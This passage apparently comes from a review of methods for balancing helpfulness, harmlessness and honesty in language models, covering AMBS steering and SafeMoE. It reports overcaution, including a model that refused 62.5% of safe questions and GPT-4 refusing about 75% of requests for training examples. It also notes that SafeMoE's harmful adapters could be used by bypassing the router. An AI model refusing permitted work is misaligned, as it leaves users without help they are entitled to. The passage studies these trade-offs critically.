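Tanwar and Atanasova also measured how often the model trained on both objectives was right in cases that at least one specialist judged correctly. The average was 57% on helpfulness tests and 62% on harmlessness tests. This standard is demanding because when two specialists disagree about a pair of answers, one of them must be right, so the combined model is marked wrong whenever it agrees with the other. The low figures therefore partly reflect how often the specialists disagreed.

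Nearly half the neurons most active for one objective were also among the most active for the other. Copying these shared neurons' activity into the model trained on both objectives pushed it in opposite directions, depending on whether the activity came from the helpful or the harmless specialist. The objectives therefore conflicted inside the network even without merging. However, these models were very small, and a larger network might have enough capacity to keep the objectives separate.

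Problems can therefore come from both the merging method and the objectives. In Choudhary and colleagues' experiment, the task vectors barely opposed each other, and much of the damage came from merging changes of very different sizes. In Tanwar and Atanasova's experiment, the objectives already conflicted in the training data.

Studies also disagree about which objectives conflict. Yang and colleagues found that training for honesty and training for harmlessness weakened each other on Llama, while Tekin and colleagues' three objectives seemed to conflict very little. Kashyap and colleagues report that honesty correlates slightly negatively with harmlessness and positively, at up to 0.52, with helpfulness.

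Such different results are more likely to come from differences between datasets than from fixed properties of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. Lou and colleagues made the conflict worse just by adding refusals to their data. After they trained a helpful model for harmlessness on this data with ordinary DPO, for one pass, it refused 62.5% of 200 safe questions. A dataset that treats refusal as the ideal harmless answer builds in a conflict with helpfulness, but the two objectives can often agree if the ideal answer warns the user and offers a safe alternative. Some conflict would remain, since no answer can both give and withhold instructions for something dangerous.

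### AMBS: keeping the pathways together

Kashyap and colleagues designed Adaptive Multi-Branch Steering (AMBS) to stop the pathways for different objectives from drifting apart. A frozen language model processes the prompt once and produces a list of numbers, h, for each token in its last layer. AMBS makes a copy of h for each objective and adds a learned shift:

hᵢ = h + Δᵢ

Each copy then produces its own probabilities for the next token. The training loss is

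L = Σᵢ Lᵢ + λ(1/T) Σₜ Σᵢ<ⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Here Lᵢ is the prediction loss on the data for objective i, T is the number of tokens, and λ weights a penalty on the distance between pathways. Every pathway starts from the same h, so the penalty depends only on the shifts. If the shifts for two objectives were (0.4, 0) and (−0.2, 0.3), the squared distance would be 0.45, and with λ at 0.1 the penalty would add 0.045 to the loss.

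The penalty helped in moderation but hurt when it was too strong, because pathways that are too close together can't serve different objectives. On Llama 2 7B, the average HHH score was 53.5 without the penalty, 56.5 with λ at 0.1, and 50.8 with λ at 1.

In the main comparison, AMBS scored 56.5 and TrinityX 55.1. But the AMBS score uses a different answer for each objective, with the helpful pathway's answer scored for helpfulness, the harmless pathway's for harmlessness, and the honest pathway's for honesty. A user needs one answer that meets all three standards. AMBS produces one by multiplying the pathways' probabilities, as multi-objective decoding does. These joint answers scored 54.6, slightly below TrinityX. The drop from 56.5 was only 1.9 points, which suggests that the pathways rarely contradicted each other badly.

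The formula for the shift is harder to reconcile with the results. As printed, it comes to

Δᵢ = bᵢAᵢBᵢ + bᵢ

where bᵢ, Aᵢ and Bᵢ stay fixed after training. Nothing in it depends on the prompt, so the harmless pathway would adjust each word's score by the same amount for a cake recipe as for a dangerous request. Multiplying the three pathways' probabilities would then have the same effect as using one pathway with the average shift. It is hard to see how such a simple change could raise Llama 2 7B's truthful-informative score from 19.3% to 98.9%, so the system that the researchers tested may have worked differently.

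In a small human study, three researchers rated 150 answers and judged 56.0% truthful with AMBS, up from 41.3% without it. Unsafe answers fell from 34.7% to 22.0%. These improvements are worthwhile, but 56.0% is far below the automatic judge's near-perfect honesty score.

### SafeMoE: safe answers from unsafe experts

AMBS constrains the model without changing the data. *Dialectics of Alignment* (Hashemzadeh, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead changes what counts as a good harmless answer. Its system, SafeMoE, learns from answers that are both safe and informative. If someone wants to dump industrial wastewater in a river, such an answer explains the harm and tries to dissuade them, whereas an ordinary safety-trained model might only refuse.

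Safe and informative answers are expensive to collect, whereas unsafe answers are plentiful. Hashemzadeh and colleagues therefore trained SafeMoE's low-rank adapters on unsafe answers, with one adapter for each type of harm. They then froze the adapters and trained only a router on 800 safe and informative answers. As in HoE, each layer adds a weighted mixture of the adapters' outputs to the output of the frozen base weights. SafeMoE's router uses the two highest-scoring adapters for each token.

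With 18 adapters on Mistral-7B, the share of safe answers rose from 17.4% to 90.8%, even though every expert had learned to give dangerous answers. The informativeness of the safe answers, which GPT-4o scored from 1 to 10, rose from 5.6 to 8.1. The researchers attribute this to the detailed subject knowledge that the adapters also contain, which the router learns to combine without the harmful parts.

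Smaller versions with four experts help to explain where the gains came from. The table averages scores over four types of harm.

| Model | Safe answers (%) | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 16.1 | 5.4 |
| Fine-tuned on 800 safe answers | 16.0 | 1.7 |
| Fine-tuned on 8,000 safe answers | 74.0 | 6.5 |
| Experts trained only to refuse | 99.5 | 5.2 |
| Experts trained on general subject knowledge | 15.7 | 2.0 |
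| Experts trained on 8,000 safe answers | 88.2 | 8.2 |
| SafeMoE, experts trained on unsafe answers | 83.5 | 7.5 |

The refusal experts were the safest but gave users very little information, even though their router was trained on the same 800 informative answers. Experts trained on safe answers beat SafeMoE on both safety and informativeness. Unsafe data can therefore substitute for safe data when safe data is scarce, but collecting good safe answers is still better if the developer can afford it.

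SafeMoE also did well on OR-Bench's prompts that look dangerous but are harmless, so it didn't become safe by refusing everything. It lost some performance on tests of general knowledge and school maths. Releasing it would also be risky, because anyone with the files could bypass the router and use the adapters trained to give harmful answers.

### Priorities and consistency

Neither method determines which objective should come first. AMBS gives each pathway a weight of one third when it writes a joint answer, which is a convenient default rather than a judgement about safety. In SafeMoE, the priority comes from the 800 examples. GPT-4 refused about 75% of the time when Hashemzadeh and colleagues asked it to write them, so they kept asking until they got informative answers, having decided before training began that these were better than refusals.

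That seems right for the parent asking about paracetamol, but someone has to decide when it no longer is. Letting users set the preference weights, as HoE does, works for humour or length. It makes less sense for dangerous requests, because the people most likely to lower the harmlessness weight include those the safeguards are meant to stop.

The tests also provide little evidence of whether a system treats the same question consistently. Kashyap and colleagues trained AMBS with three random seeds, and the average score varied by only about 0.3 points. Retraining therefore gives similar averages, but one trained model could still respond differently to two wordings of a question. SafeMoE's main results include tests of how often an attacker who keeps rephrasing a harmful request eventually succeeds, but these don't measure whether ordinary users get the same advice however they phrase a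 question. Neither set of results measures whether a model keeps to the same policy over several turns of a conversation.

A direct test would ask the paracetamol question in dozens of wordings, both at the start of a conversation and later, and count how often the response switched between advice and refusal. Average scores can hide a serious problem. If a system handles 90% of wordings properly and its mistakes are independent, someone who asks in five different ways has a 41% chance of getting at least one bad answer.
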